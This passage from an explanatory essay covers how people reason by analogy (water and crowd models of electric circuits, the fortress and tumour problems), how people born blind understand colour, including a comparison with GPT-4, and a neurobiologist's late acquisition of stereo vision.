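5. They project any further relations that connect with the shared ones, as guesses to check.

People don't have to follow this order. Someone unsure what corresponds to a battery can start from the relations and look for whatever pushes the water. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, describe the theory as a common standard and list two further requirements: each object can have only one counterpart, and if two relations match, the objects they relate must match too.

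Gentner's rules depend only on how a person's knowledge fits together, not on what it is about. Gentner chose such rules because an analogy could never teach people anything new if they carried over only what already seemed appropriate to the target. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, prefer to count a feature as relevant if it affects whether the person can reach their goal. For someone trying to light a lamp, pressure is relevant under both approaches and wetness is not.

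### Ohm's law and four circuits

Pressure is how hard water pushes on each unit of area, and flow rate is how much water passes a point each second. A taller tank produces more pressure at its outlet, and more pressure produces more flow, while a narrower pipe reduces the flow. In a circuit, voltage corresponds to pressure, current to flow rate and resistance to narrowness. The distinction between pressure and flow is useful because beginners often merge voltage and current into a single idea of strength. One person told Gentner and Gentner that volts are "the strength of the current available to you in an outlet".

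Ohm's law makes the relations exact:

I = V / R

I is the current in amperes (A), V the voltage in volts (V), and R the resistance in ohms (Ω). A 6-volt battery sends 6 / 3 = 2 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor. Beginners usually learn only a rule of thumb from the water analogy, that flow increases with force and decreases with drag.

This rule fails for some combinations of components. Two components are in series if they come one after the other on a single path, and in parallel if they are on separate branches. The table shows what happens with identical 6-volt batteries and 3-ohm resistors.

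| Circuit | Voltage | Total resistance | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 6 V | 3 Ω | 2 A |
| Two batteries in series | 12 V | 3 Ω | 4 A |
| Two batteries in parallel | 6 V | 3 Ω | 2 A |
| Two resistors in series | 6 V | 6 Ω | 1 A |
| Two resistors in parallel | 6 V | 1.5 Ω | 4 A |

The rule of thumb gives the right answer for both series circuits and the wrong answer for both parallel ones. Picturing batteries as water tanks can correct the error for batteries. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water, which doubles the pressure and the flow. Placing two tanks side by side leaves the height unchanged, so the flow stays the same, although the water lasts longer.

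For resistors, it helps more to imagine a crowd pushing through a gate than water flowing through a pipe. If people have to pass through two gates in a row, fewer get through each minute, but if the gates are side by side, twice as many do. Narrow pipes work the same way, but people tend to think of them as obstacles and assume that two must reduce the flow, even side by side. Gentner and Gentner interviewed one person who made this mistake with pipes. When the interviewer suggested a crowd instead, the person quickly worked out that two gates side by side would let twice as many people through.

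### Thinking of water and thinking of crowds

Gentner and Gentner used this difference to test whether people reason with such analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. If people reason with them, those who think of water should do better with batteries, and those who think of crowds should do better with resistors. If they only borrow the vocabulary, both groups should make the same mistakes.

In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics compared each of the four combinations with the simple circuit, then described how they had thought about electricity. Seven had consistently thought of a flowing fluid and understood how water tanks behave, and eight had consistently thought of moving objects. As predicted, the first group did better with batteries than with resistors, and the second did the reverse. Fifteen people is a small sample, and some may have settled on an analogy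 only when they had to describe their thinking. But a difference in general ability would not explain why each group did better with a different component.

In the second experiment, eighteen students learned Ohm's law along with one of three assigned analogies: water from raised tanks, water from a pump, or mice that run through gates while a loudspeaker urges them on. The students answered each question both by choosing "greater", "equal" or "less" and by marking a scale.

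| Answer | Tanks | Pump | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors give at least as much current as one (choice) | 70% | 58% | 93% |
| Parallel resistors give more current than one (scale) | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| Parallel batteries give the same voltage as one (choice) | 40% | 33% | 64% |
| Parallel batteries give the same voltage as one (scale) | 20% | 33% | 86% |

The mice analogy helped with resistors, but the evidence is weaker than the first row suggests. That row also counts the wrong answer "equal", and the difference in the stricter second row could be due to chance. The prediction that students who learned about tanks would do best on batteries failed. The mice group scored higher, and its lead on the scale was statistically significant.

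Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason why the tanks did not help. When they asked the same students about flow from combinations of tanks, only 35% of the answers were correct. Interviews with other people showed that even college-educated adults often think water starts out strong and weakens along the pipe. People cannot carry over a distinction that they have not grasped in the base. But this does not explain why the mice group did so well with batteries, since only 32% of its answers about mice were correct. The students also had only a page of text from which to learn their model, and some may never have used the model.

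### Having an analogy and noticing it

A physics teacher gives students the comparison with water, but people who face a new problem alone have to think of a comparison themselves. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) found that most people fail to do this even when they have just read a suitable story.

They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, both with prompting.

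Gick and Holyoak wrote a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. In one experiment, 76% of participants who read the story and were told it might contain a hint proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of those who read no story. In another version, the general sends the same groups down the same roads, but to put on an impressive parade. Of those who read this version, 49% proposed the converging rays, so people benefited when the problems matched as well as the solutions.

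In a later experiment, people memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Holyoak and Koh put the typical solution rates at about 10% without a story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both.

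To have an analogy, a person therefore needs only to remember the base and be able to map it. To notice the analogy, they must also find the base among everything else they remember without knowing what they are looking for, unless a hint removes the need to search. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it. An army and a ray have little in common on the surface, so a problem about a tumour is more likely to remind people of other medical problems than of an army.

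Holyoak and Koh tested the role of resemblance with a problem about a laser, which is much more like an X-ray than an army is. They recruited students whose psychology textbook explained Duncker's problem. Several days later, without mentioning the textbook, they asked the students how to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Of these students, 81% found the converging solution, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks.

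People can also get better at noticing less obvious analogies. In Gick and Holyoak (1983), *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, some participants read two stories with converging solutions and wrote down what the stories had in common. In the second story, a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. These participants solved the radiation problem more often than those who had read only one such story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing two stories from the effect of only reading them.

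| Condition | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two stories, problem at once | 47% | 68% |
| Read two stories without comparing, problem at once | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories, problem after 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories, problem after a week | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories helped people notice the analogy but made little difference to whether they could use it after a hint. This benefit disappeared after people spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Catrambone and Holyoak got people to solve the problem unprompted a week later, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the problem slightly. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) nevertheless call comparison the best-established way to help people transfer what they have learned. A physics student could likewise understand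 water tanks perfectly but not think of them when answering an exam question about parallel batteries.

### How analogies mislead

Noticing an analogy can also hinder problem solving. Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants read a version in which the general digs a tunnel to the fortress. Eight out of ten then suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, although the problem ruled out an operation, compared with five out of ten who read no story. In the larger experiment, those who read the original fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 for those who read nothing, so an analogy can stop people from considering alternatives.

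Spiro, Coulson and colleagues found that many medical students shared the same misconceptions about important biological ideas. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) attributes some misconceptions to analogies. One analogy in this work compares a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. It explains how many small pulls add up to a large force, but rowers pull in time with each other, whereas the tiny molecular arms inside a muscle pull at different moments, which a student who knows only about the rowers has no reason to suspect.

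An analogy can also mislead by leaving something out. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss teachers who compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, and nothing in them corresponds to the processes that control which genes are active. Hardly any base matches its target in every respect. Gray and Holyoak still recommend such analogies if the teacher recognizes where they fail, because a simplified picture directs attention to the most important relations.

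Spiro and colleagues proposed teaching several analogies for the same subject, so that each corrects errors the others cause. Shute (1996) suggests that a separate analogy for each aspect of a subject may work better than one that is adequate for all. She also notes that Spiro and colleagues' warnings may apply mainly to complex subjects. With circuits, a teacher could use tanks for batteries and crowds for resistors. The student would then need to know when to switch between them, and Gentner and Gentner did not test a group that had learned both analogies.

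Another analogy can correct a specific mistake. Many students believe that a bulb uses up current, so less comes out than goes in. According to an article from TIE, a service for international schools, Dupin and Johsua found in 1989 that many students kept this belief even after seeing that the current was the same on both sides of the bulb. A comparison with a train on a circular track was more persuasive. If the carriages form a closed loop, the same number must pass every point each minute, and anything that rubs against one carriage slows the whole train.

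Students sometimes reject a correct analogy because the two cases seem too different. The physics educator John Clement developed bridging analogies for this situation. For example, students readily accept that a spring pushes back on a hand, but many deny that a table pushes up on a book. The teacher can put a book on thick foam, then on a thin, flexible board, and then on the table. Each case is similar enough to the one before that students find it hard to say where the pushing stops.

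What the teacher wants students to learn also matters. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, by Donnelly and McDaniel, reports four experiments comparing literal explanations of scientific ideas with explanations by analogy. Students answered basic questions more accurately after the literal version, but did better on inference questions after the analogy. Students may not need the water tanks to recite the definition of voltage, but the tanks could help them predict what a new circuit will do.

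### When an analogy justifies a conclusion

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided every analogy into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the features we know the two systems share, the negative analogy of those we know they don't, and the neutral analogy of those we have yet to check. Any new discovery has to come from the neutral analogy. In Hesse's comparison of sound with light, the need for a medium belonged to the neutral analogy until experiments failed to find one for light, when it became part of the negative analogy.

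| Part of the analogy | Water and electricity |
|---|---|
| Positive | More pressure or voltage produces more flow |
| Negative | Water pours out of a cut pipe, but current stops when someone cuts the wire |
| Neutral, for a beginner | Water in a long pipe keeps moving briefly when the pump stops, and perhaps current does too |

A beginner who guesses that current, like moving water, tends to keep flowing is right, at least about a coil of wire. The current in a coil tends to continue for a moment, which is why opening a switch can produce a spark. But the analogy suggests the wrong explanation, because water keeps moving due to its mass, whereas the current continues due to the coil's magnetic field.

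A relation can also belong to the positive analogy only qualitatively. A narrower pipe carries less water and a thinner wire carries less current, other things being equal. But halving the diameter cuts the current in a wire to a quarter, while it cuts a slow, smooth flow of water in a pipe to a sixteenth. Anyone who used the pipe to calculate the current in the halved wire would get a quarter of the true value.

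Hesse thought that an analogical inference has some justification if the features involved are causally connected in the familiar system and none of the known differences between the systems is essential to that connection. Two water tanks side by side produce no more pressure than one, because pressure depends on the water's height, not its amount. The inference from parallel tanks to parallel batteries is good if a battery's voltage likewise does not depend on its size. Voltage depends mainly on the battery's chemistry, which is why a small AA battery and a much larger D battery both supply 1.5 volts. A learner who knows this has good reason to expect the same voltage from two batteries in parallel, while one who knows only that batteries are somehow like tanks has a hypothesis to test with a voltmeter.

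Direct experience would help such a learner very little. The nearest anyone comes to perceiving a current is an electric shock, and feeling a jolt or a burning pain does not teach them that two resistors side by side let more current through than one. Physicists cannot see a current either. They understand circuits better than beginners because they can measure and calculate, and a student who can use Ohm's law with confidence no longer needs the water analogy.

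## Colour as understood by people born blind

Nobody has seen an electric current before learning about it, but people born blind have to understand colour when nearly everybody around them can see it and often mentions it. Locke thought they could not do it. In his chapter on the names of simple ideas, he told of a studious blind man who had puzzled over visible things, consulted his books and friends, and one day boasted that he understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked what scarlet was, the man replied that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

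Locke thought that anyone who tries to learn the name of a simple idea from words alone will give the kind of answer the blind man gave, that scarlet is like the sound of a trumpet. But the answer has some merit, because scarlet stands out among colours much as a trumpet stands out in an orchestra, and armies have used both. If the man worked this out from how his friends used the word, he had learned something true about scarlet. He could not have learned from the comparison which things are scarlet, or that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue.

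The American writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, chose her analogies more carefully. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she wrote that she understood how scarlet can differ from crimson because she knew that an orange does not smell like a grapefruit. Since smells and tastes vary by small degrees, she supposed that colours have shades. In Gentner's terms, Keller carried over a relation, a small difference between two members of the same family, but not the smells themselves. She also associated white with purity and red with love, shame or strength, and she must have learned these associations largely from books and conversation. Her case is imperfect evidence about people born blind, because she had seen colours as a baby and believed that some trace of them had stayed with her.

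Bedny (2019) recounts that early educational psychologists such as Thomas Cutsforth called blind people's use of words for colour and light "verbalisms", because they believed the words had no meaning for the speaker. On this view, a blind child who says that grass is green is only repeating a phrase. One way to test this is to put the child in a situation for which nobody has taught them a phrase.

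Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli and described her in *Language and Experience* (1985). When they told Kelli, aged four, to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to make it so that her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket, which suggests she knew that her mother's seeing worked differently from her own looking. According to Bedny, she also understood that colours are physical properties that sighted people could perceive and she could not. Kelli could hardly have done all this by repeating phrases. This answers the objection that she used the words without understanding them, but a child can know that colours are visible without knowing much about any of them.

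Blindness seems to affect which words children say first. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children whose parents reported vocabularies of the same size. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

### Sorting animals

Later studies of adults examined how much blind people know about appearance and how they learn it. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) introduces the question with the Clabbert, a tree-dwelling creature from J. K. Rowling's *Fantastic Beasts and Where to Find Them*. It looks like a cross between a monkey and a frog, with mottled green skin, webbed hands and feet, short horns and many sharp teeth.

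A listener could memorise this description, but could also infer most of it. Someone told only that the Clabbert is part monkey and part frog, and swings between branches, could infer long arms from the monkey and hairless skin from the frog, though they would never guess the horns. A blind listener could make these inferences as well as a sighted one if both knew the same things about monkeys and frogs.

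These two ways of learning would leave blind people knowing different things about real animals. If they mainly remember what sighted people tell them, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. If they infer an animal's appearance from its kind, they should know most about the features that depend on kind. Shape depends heavily on kind, since nearly all birds have wings and a beak, but colour hardly does, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

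Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education to sort cards bearing the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour, making as many piles as they liked. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two together. They then correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

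To measure how easy a feature is to describe, they asked people to label their piles and scored the sighted people's labels with a formula called Simpson's Diversity Index:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the total number of words people used for the piles that contained a given animal, and nᵢ is the number of times they used each different word. D is the chance that two words drawn at random from these are the same. If people used ten words for the elephant's piles, seven of them "grey" and three "silver", D would be (42 + 6) / 90, or about 0.53.

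| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The two groups agreed least about colour, which was by far the easiest feature to describe, and most about shape, which was the hardest. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, one would expect the opposite. The sighted group made clear piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, among others, and the blind group did not. The blind group's colour piles correlated weakly with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while the sighted group's showed almost no correlation (0.03).

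The mistakes are better evidence of inference than the correlations. In a separate task, people chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. Half of the blind participants chose fur for hippos, 45% for rhinos and 30% for elephants, while over 95% of the sighted participants chose skin. Probably nobody had told the blind participants that hippos are furry, but they knew that hippos are land mammals and that most land mammals have fur. Similarly, 55% of the blind participants chose scales for sharks, as one would expect for a fish, while 75% of the sighted participants chose skin. In this case inference was more accurate than sight, because sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

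In another task, participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one whose shape differed most from the other two. When the animals were a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of the sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Of the blind participants, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

The blind group also knew less about individual animals than about groups of animals. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But only the sighted group consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants.

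Some of the differences may have little to do with appearance. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar overall, and the two groups disagreed somewhat about what the animals eat, which surprised Kim and colleagues. Sighted people may know more about animals in general, partly from watching them.

### The dispute about descriptions

The argument from colour assumes that sighted people mention the features they find easy to describe. Later in 2019, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. For example, they talked about white elephants more than grey ones. When speakers gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25% of the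 time.

The likely reason is that people tend not to say what their listeners already know. Hardly anyone mentions that a ball is round, and people mention an elephant's colour mainly when it is unusual. A blind person who learned only from descriptions would therefore get poor information about animals' colours and do badly at sorting animals by colour, as the participants did. Kim and colleagues had considered that people might rarely talk about animals' colours, but knew of no evidence for it.

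Ostarek and colleagues also objected that inference from kind cannot come first. Before a person can infer that an ostrich has feathers, they have to learn, probably from what people say, that it is a bird and that birds have feathers. They concluded that learning from descriptions and learning by inference are too intertwined for either to take precedence.

Their reply undermines the argument from colour, but it doesn't explain why blind participants said hippos have fur, or the choice of the giraffe. People who relied only on descriptions might not have known what covers a hippo, but then their wrong answers should have been scattered among fur, feathers and scales. So there is still good evidence that blind people infer shape and texture. For colour, it is hard to tell whether the blind participants had too little to infer from or had heard too few useful descriptions.

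Locke had a third explanation. As he argued about the statue, a blind person knows shapes by touch, so being told that something is round means as much to them as to anyone else. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect this with white things they remember, but a blind person can only connect one word with another, and that kind of link may be easier to forget. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out.

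People can also learn a fact from which words tend to occur together, even if nobody states it. An animal that speakers often mention along with snow and ice is more likely to be white than one they mention along with jungles. Campbell and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Lewis and colleagues in which such patterns in ordinary language were related to how blind and sighted people matched animals with colours. The relationship was stronger for the blind participants, who had no memories of the animals' colours to use instead.

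### Two bananas and an imaginary island

A person who reasons about colour should be able to answer some questions about a thing without knowing its colour. In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues tested this with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments.

In the first experiment, participants named the common colours of objects. Half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants. They also rated how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour, and the two groups largely agreed. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books were less likely to. So a person can be wrong about the colour of bananas but still know that two bananas will probably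 have the same colour.

The researchers also asked how likely two people would be to do the same thing with an object. Both groups now rated artefacts higher than natural things, since people can do many things with a leaf but mostly just drive a car. Participants therefore did not think natural things were more uniform in every way.

In the second experiment, the participants imagined exploring a remote island and discovering an unknown civilisation. Its objects included green gems called Enly, which the islanders used for power, and yellow devices called Kanpas, which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. After hearing the colour of one such object, the participants rated how likely the next one was to be the same colour. Neither group had seen or heard of the objects before, so neither could answer from memory.

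The blind and sighted participants again gave very similar answers, expecting natural objects and artefacts with a functional colour to match in colour more than other artefacts. With real objects, the sighted group had distinguished more sharply between natural things and ordinary artefacts, perhaps because they had seen so many strawberries and cars. This difference between the groups disappeared with the island's objects, which allow the fairest comparison because the sighted participants had never seen them either.

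In the third experiment, participants gave explanations, which coders classified without knowing which group each came from. For natural things, about a third of each group said that the colour just is that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects with a functional colour, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed more on ordinary artefacts, where 64% of one group and 44% of the other mentioned someone's taste.

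A sensible explanation can still support a false belief. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), one blind participant thought that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. Dark things do absorb more heat, as anyone can feel by touching a black car in the sun. But the participant didn't know that polar bears' fur is white, or know enough about how they hunt to guess that they need to blend in with the snow.

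In a study announced by the National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants were weakest on isolated facts, such as the colour of a banana, and strongest on why things have the colours they do. This is almost the opposite of a common intuition, which Bedny describes in the announcement and traces to Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding.

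### What a theory adds to a list

Psychologists call such an everyday causal account an intuitive theory. For colour, it might include the ideas that plants of the same kind look alike because they grow in the same way, that people choose the colours of the things they make, and that they use the same colour consistently when the colour carries a message. Sighted children use similar ideas. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that children prefer to explain the colour of flowers by causes such as sun and rain, and the colour of cans by what somebody wanted.

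A list of memorised facts, such as that stop signs are red and bananas are yellow, covers only objects the person has heard about. For an Enly gem, the person can at best look for the most similar object on the list. A theory that connects an object's colour to how the object came about and what it is for also covers objects unlike any the person has heard about, and it takes up less memory. But it can't replace the list completely. Someone could infer from what school buses are for that they are probably all the same bright colour, but not that this colour is yellow. Most blind people know that it is, so somebody must have told them.

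Hauptman and colleagues tested whether people use such a theory to judge how many colours an object has. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults about 30 pairs of artefacts, each pair matched in general shape. Having many colours helps one artefact in each pair do its job but is irrelevant or distracting in the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit-flavoured sweets, whose colours indicate their flavour, were paired with mild painkillers.

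Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and by about the same amount. Another 20 sighted people had rated how much many colours would help each object serve its purpose. Their ratings predicted both groups' answers almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. The two groups also chose similar colours, with more red, blue and green for things like the fairy tale book and more black and white for things like the manual.

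This fits the idea that blind people work out the number of colours from an object's purpose, but it doesn't prove it. They may also have heard that children's books are colourful, and the ratings of how helpful colours were came from sighted people, who already knew what most of the objects look like. The participants' explanations give some further support. Asked about the fairy tale book, a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and colours attract a child's attention.

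To find out how much of this information is available in language, the researchers asked the same questions of a 2023 version of GPT-4 trained only on text. The table shows how well its answers and those of the two groups matched. The first column gives the average correlation between one person's answers and the other party's. The second uses group averages and only the difference in the number of colours given to the two objects in each pair, so the columns are not directly comparable.

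| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 also estimated more colours for objects that benefit from them, so text alone contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are. But across all the objects, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with GPT-4. For scrapbooking tape, GPT-4's estimate was far above its average, while both groups of people gave typical estimates.

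Hauptman and colleagues conclude from the second column that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways, because blind people's differences within pairs were significantly related to those of sighted people and GPT-4's were not. But with only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.23 and 0.51 could easily be due to chance. The blind group's differences also matched GPT-4's at least as well as the sighted group's, as one might expect if blind people and GPT-4 had both learned about colour from language.

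GPT-4 and people born blind differ more clearly in what they find easy. GPT-4 readily gives the colours of aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink), although smaller models can make mistakes such as calling bananas green. In the 2021 study, half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow, yet the blind participants could explain the colours of things about as well as sighted people could. GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and can store far more of it, so it has less need of a theory. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it has something like a theory anyway. Its explanations cannot settle the question, since it justified its answer about instruction manuals by citing "most I've seen" when it had never seen any.

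Bedny worked on all three studies. In 2019 and 2025, she and her colleagues tested blind people attending conventions of the National Federation of the Blind in the United States. The 2019 group averaged more than 15 years of education. Blind people with less schooling, or less contact with sighted people, might know less about colour.

### What remains different

Blind people know the colours of some familiar things. Landau and Gleitman reported that at four, Kelli knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately. But they did not use colour when sorting these foods into groups, so knowing the colours seemed to play little part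 in how they thought about them.

Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who were blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how much people experience each thing through different senses. The average ratings for sight did not differ significantly, at 4.1 in the blind group and 4.4 in the sighted group. For touch, the blind group's average was higher (3.4 compared with 2.7). The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise always answer 0 for sight. The results therefore show that blind people know how much others rely on sight, but not that they think of things, such as a peacock, in the same way as sighted people do.

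Blind people also know how sighted people connect colours with each other and with the other senses. They judge orange to be more like red than like blue, and, as Campbell and colleagues note, they link red with heat and blue with cold much as sighted people do. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. People can evidently learn such associations through language without experiencing colour, though seeing colours seems to strengthen them. Locke's blind man could have learned to connect scarlet with a trumpet in this way.

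A blind person cannot recognize scarlet unaided, but a phone app that names colours aloud can help them match a shirt with a pair of trousers. They rely on the app as a physicist relies on a meter to detect a current, although the physicist is not missing a visual experience that other people have.

None of these studies tested whether people born blind know how colours look, and it is hard to see how such questions could. Sorting, rating and explaining test what a person can infer, and GPT-4 did much of this without having seen anything. Locke could therefore accept every result and still deny that the participants had the idea of scarlet, by which he meant the sensation and its copies in thought. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who has never seen a colour, lacks it too, even though she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. The results do count against Locke's further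 claim that someone who lacks the idea can never learn what the word means. The blind participants used colour words to make predictions about new objects and to give reasons. They also disagreed with sighted people about the colour of polar bears, which they could not have done unless both groups meant the same thing by "black".

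## A neurobiologist who gained depth perception in middle age

The blind people in these studies never saw colours, so nobody could ask them whether colour was what they had expected. Susan Barry, an American neurobiologist, can answer that kind of question about depth perception. She knew the science well but lacked an important part of depth perception herself until she gained it at 48.

A person with normal vision sees each object from two slightly different positions, one for each eye. The brain compares the two images and uses the difference between them, the disparity, to judge distance. This is stereo vision. For two objects straight ahead at distances d₁ and d₂, the disparity is roughly

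disparity = e × (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

Here e is the distance between the eyes, about 6.3 centimetres. Two snowflakes 2 and 2.1 metres away have a disparity of 0.063 × (1/2 − 1/2.1), or 0.0015 radians, a little under a tenth of a degree. Someone who has never had stereo vision can do this calculation as well as anyone else.

Barry had been cross-eyed since early infancy. Three childhood operations made her eyes look straight, but her eyes still did not point at quite the same place, and she used one at a time. In Lehrer's interview with her, *From 2-D to 3-D Sight*, she says she assumed her vision was normal until a college lecture about cross-eyed cats. The professor explained that such cats probably have no stereo vision, and that they cannot gain it after a critical period early in life. Barry went straight to the library, tried every stereo test she could find, and failed them all.

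She met the neurologist Oliver Sacks at a party for her astronaut husband's launch, about nine years before she told him of her new vision. In Web of Stories' *How I first met 'Stereo Sue'*, Sacks recalls asking whether she could imagine stereo vision. She said she thought so, since she was a professor of neurobiology and had read David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's classic papers. In her later letter, she reminded him of this answer and added, "I was wrong."

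In between, the optometrist Theresa Ruggiero had given her exercises that taught her to aim both eyes at the same point at the same time. Leaves and light fixtures now seemed to float, and she could see the volumes of space between branches. The Marginalian's *The Art of Allowing Change* (2024) quotes her first letter to Sacks, in which she describes stopping on her way to lunch to watch the snow. Snow had always seemed to fall in a flat sheet a little in front of her. Now she could see the space between the flakes and felt that she was among them.

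Barry had wrongly expected stereo vision to "augment my perception of depth" without changing it fundamentally, according to her book *Fixing My Gaze*, quoted in *New Approaches to 3D Vision*. Augmenting is one of Hume's four operations, and Barry had applied it to the depth she already saw. *Something else about Mary the neuroscientist* (2006), by a philosopher who had written about her, reports that she told him she had studied descriptions of stereo vision and thought she could at least roughly imagine it. The experience turned out to be completely different from what she had imagined. She said that she could now perceive space itself, and had not realised before that she couldn't.

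### How far to trust her report

Sacks wondered at first whether Barry was deluding herself. In Web of Stories' *'Stereo Sue' acquires stereoscopic vision at the age of 50*, he describes visiting her with two colleagues and bringing stereograms, pairs of images in which only a person with stereo vision can see print at different depths. Barry could see the depths. All four also looked at a geometrical figure through red and green glasses and judged how far its tip rose above the page. Barry put it at about 4 centimetres, the two colleagues at 6 or 7, and Sacks at 12. So she did have stereo vision, though she called it shallow, and she may still not know what it is like to see as much depth as Sacks did.

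These tests could not check her memory of what she had once imagined. Nobody wrote it down at the time, and the contrast with her new vision may have made the old idea seem poorer than it was. The accounts of her reply to Sacks also differ. In *Susan Barry*, an article for the college where Barry taught, Savoie writes that Barry answered without much thought that of course she could imagine it. In NHPR's *Going Binocular*, she told him that she didn't think she was missing very much. Although someone who answers casually at a party has not really tested what they can imagine, Barry had read about stereo vision for years, so another minute's thought probably would not have changed much.

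Depth was not entirely new to her either, because one eye is enough to see that near objects hide far ones, that parallel lines appear to converge, and that nearby things shift more than distant ones as a person walks. The title of *Unimpaired perception of relative depth from perspective cues in strabismus* indicates that people with misaligned eyes judge depth from perspective about as well as anyone else. McIntosh (2025) notes in *A classroom-based test of the absolute depth theory of stereopsis* that even the impression of solid, palpable depth doesn't require two eyes. A picture can look more solid with one eye closed, because seeing it with both eyes reveals that the page is flat.

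If one eye is enough for that impression, Barry's surprise is puzzling. Her explanation is that people with normal vision who close one eye fill in the missing depth from a lifetime of seeing with two. On this view, they can't learn how she used to see by covering an eye, just as she couldn't learn how they saw by reading. McIntosh's explanation does not depend on past stereo vision, so if it is right, Barry may already have had some of what she thinks she gained.

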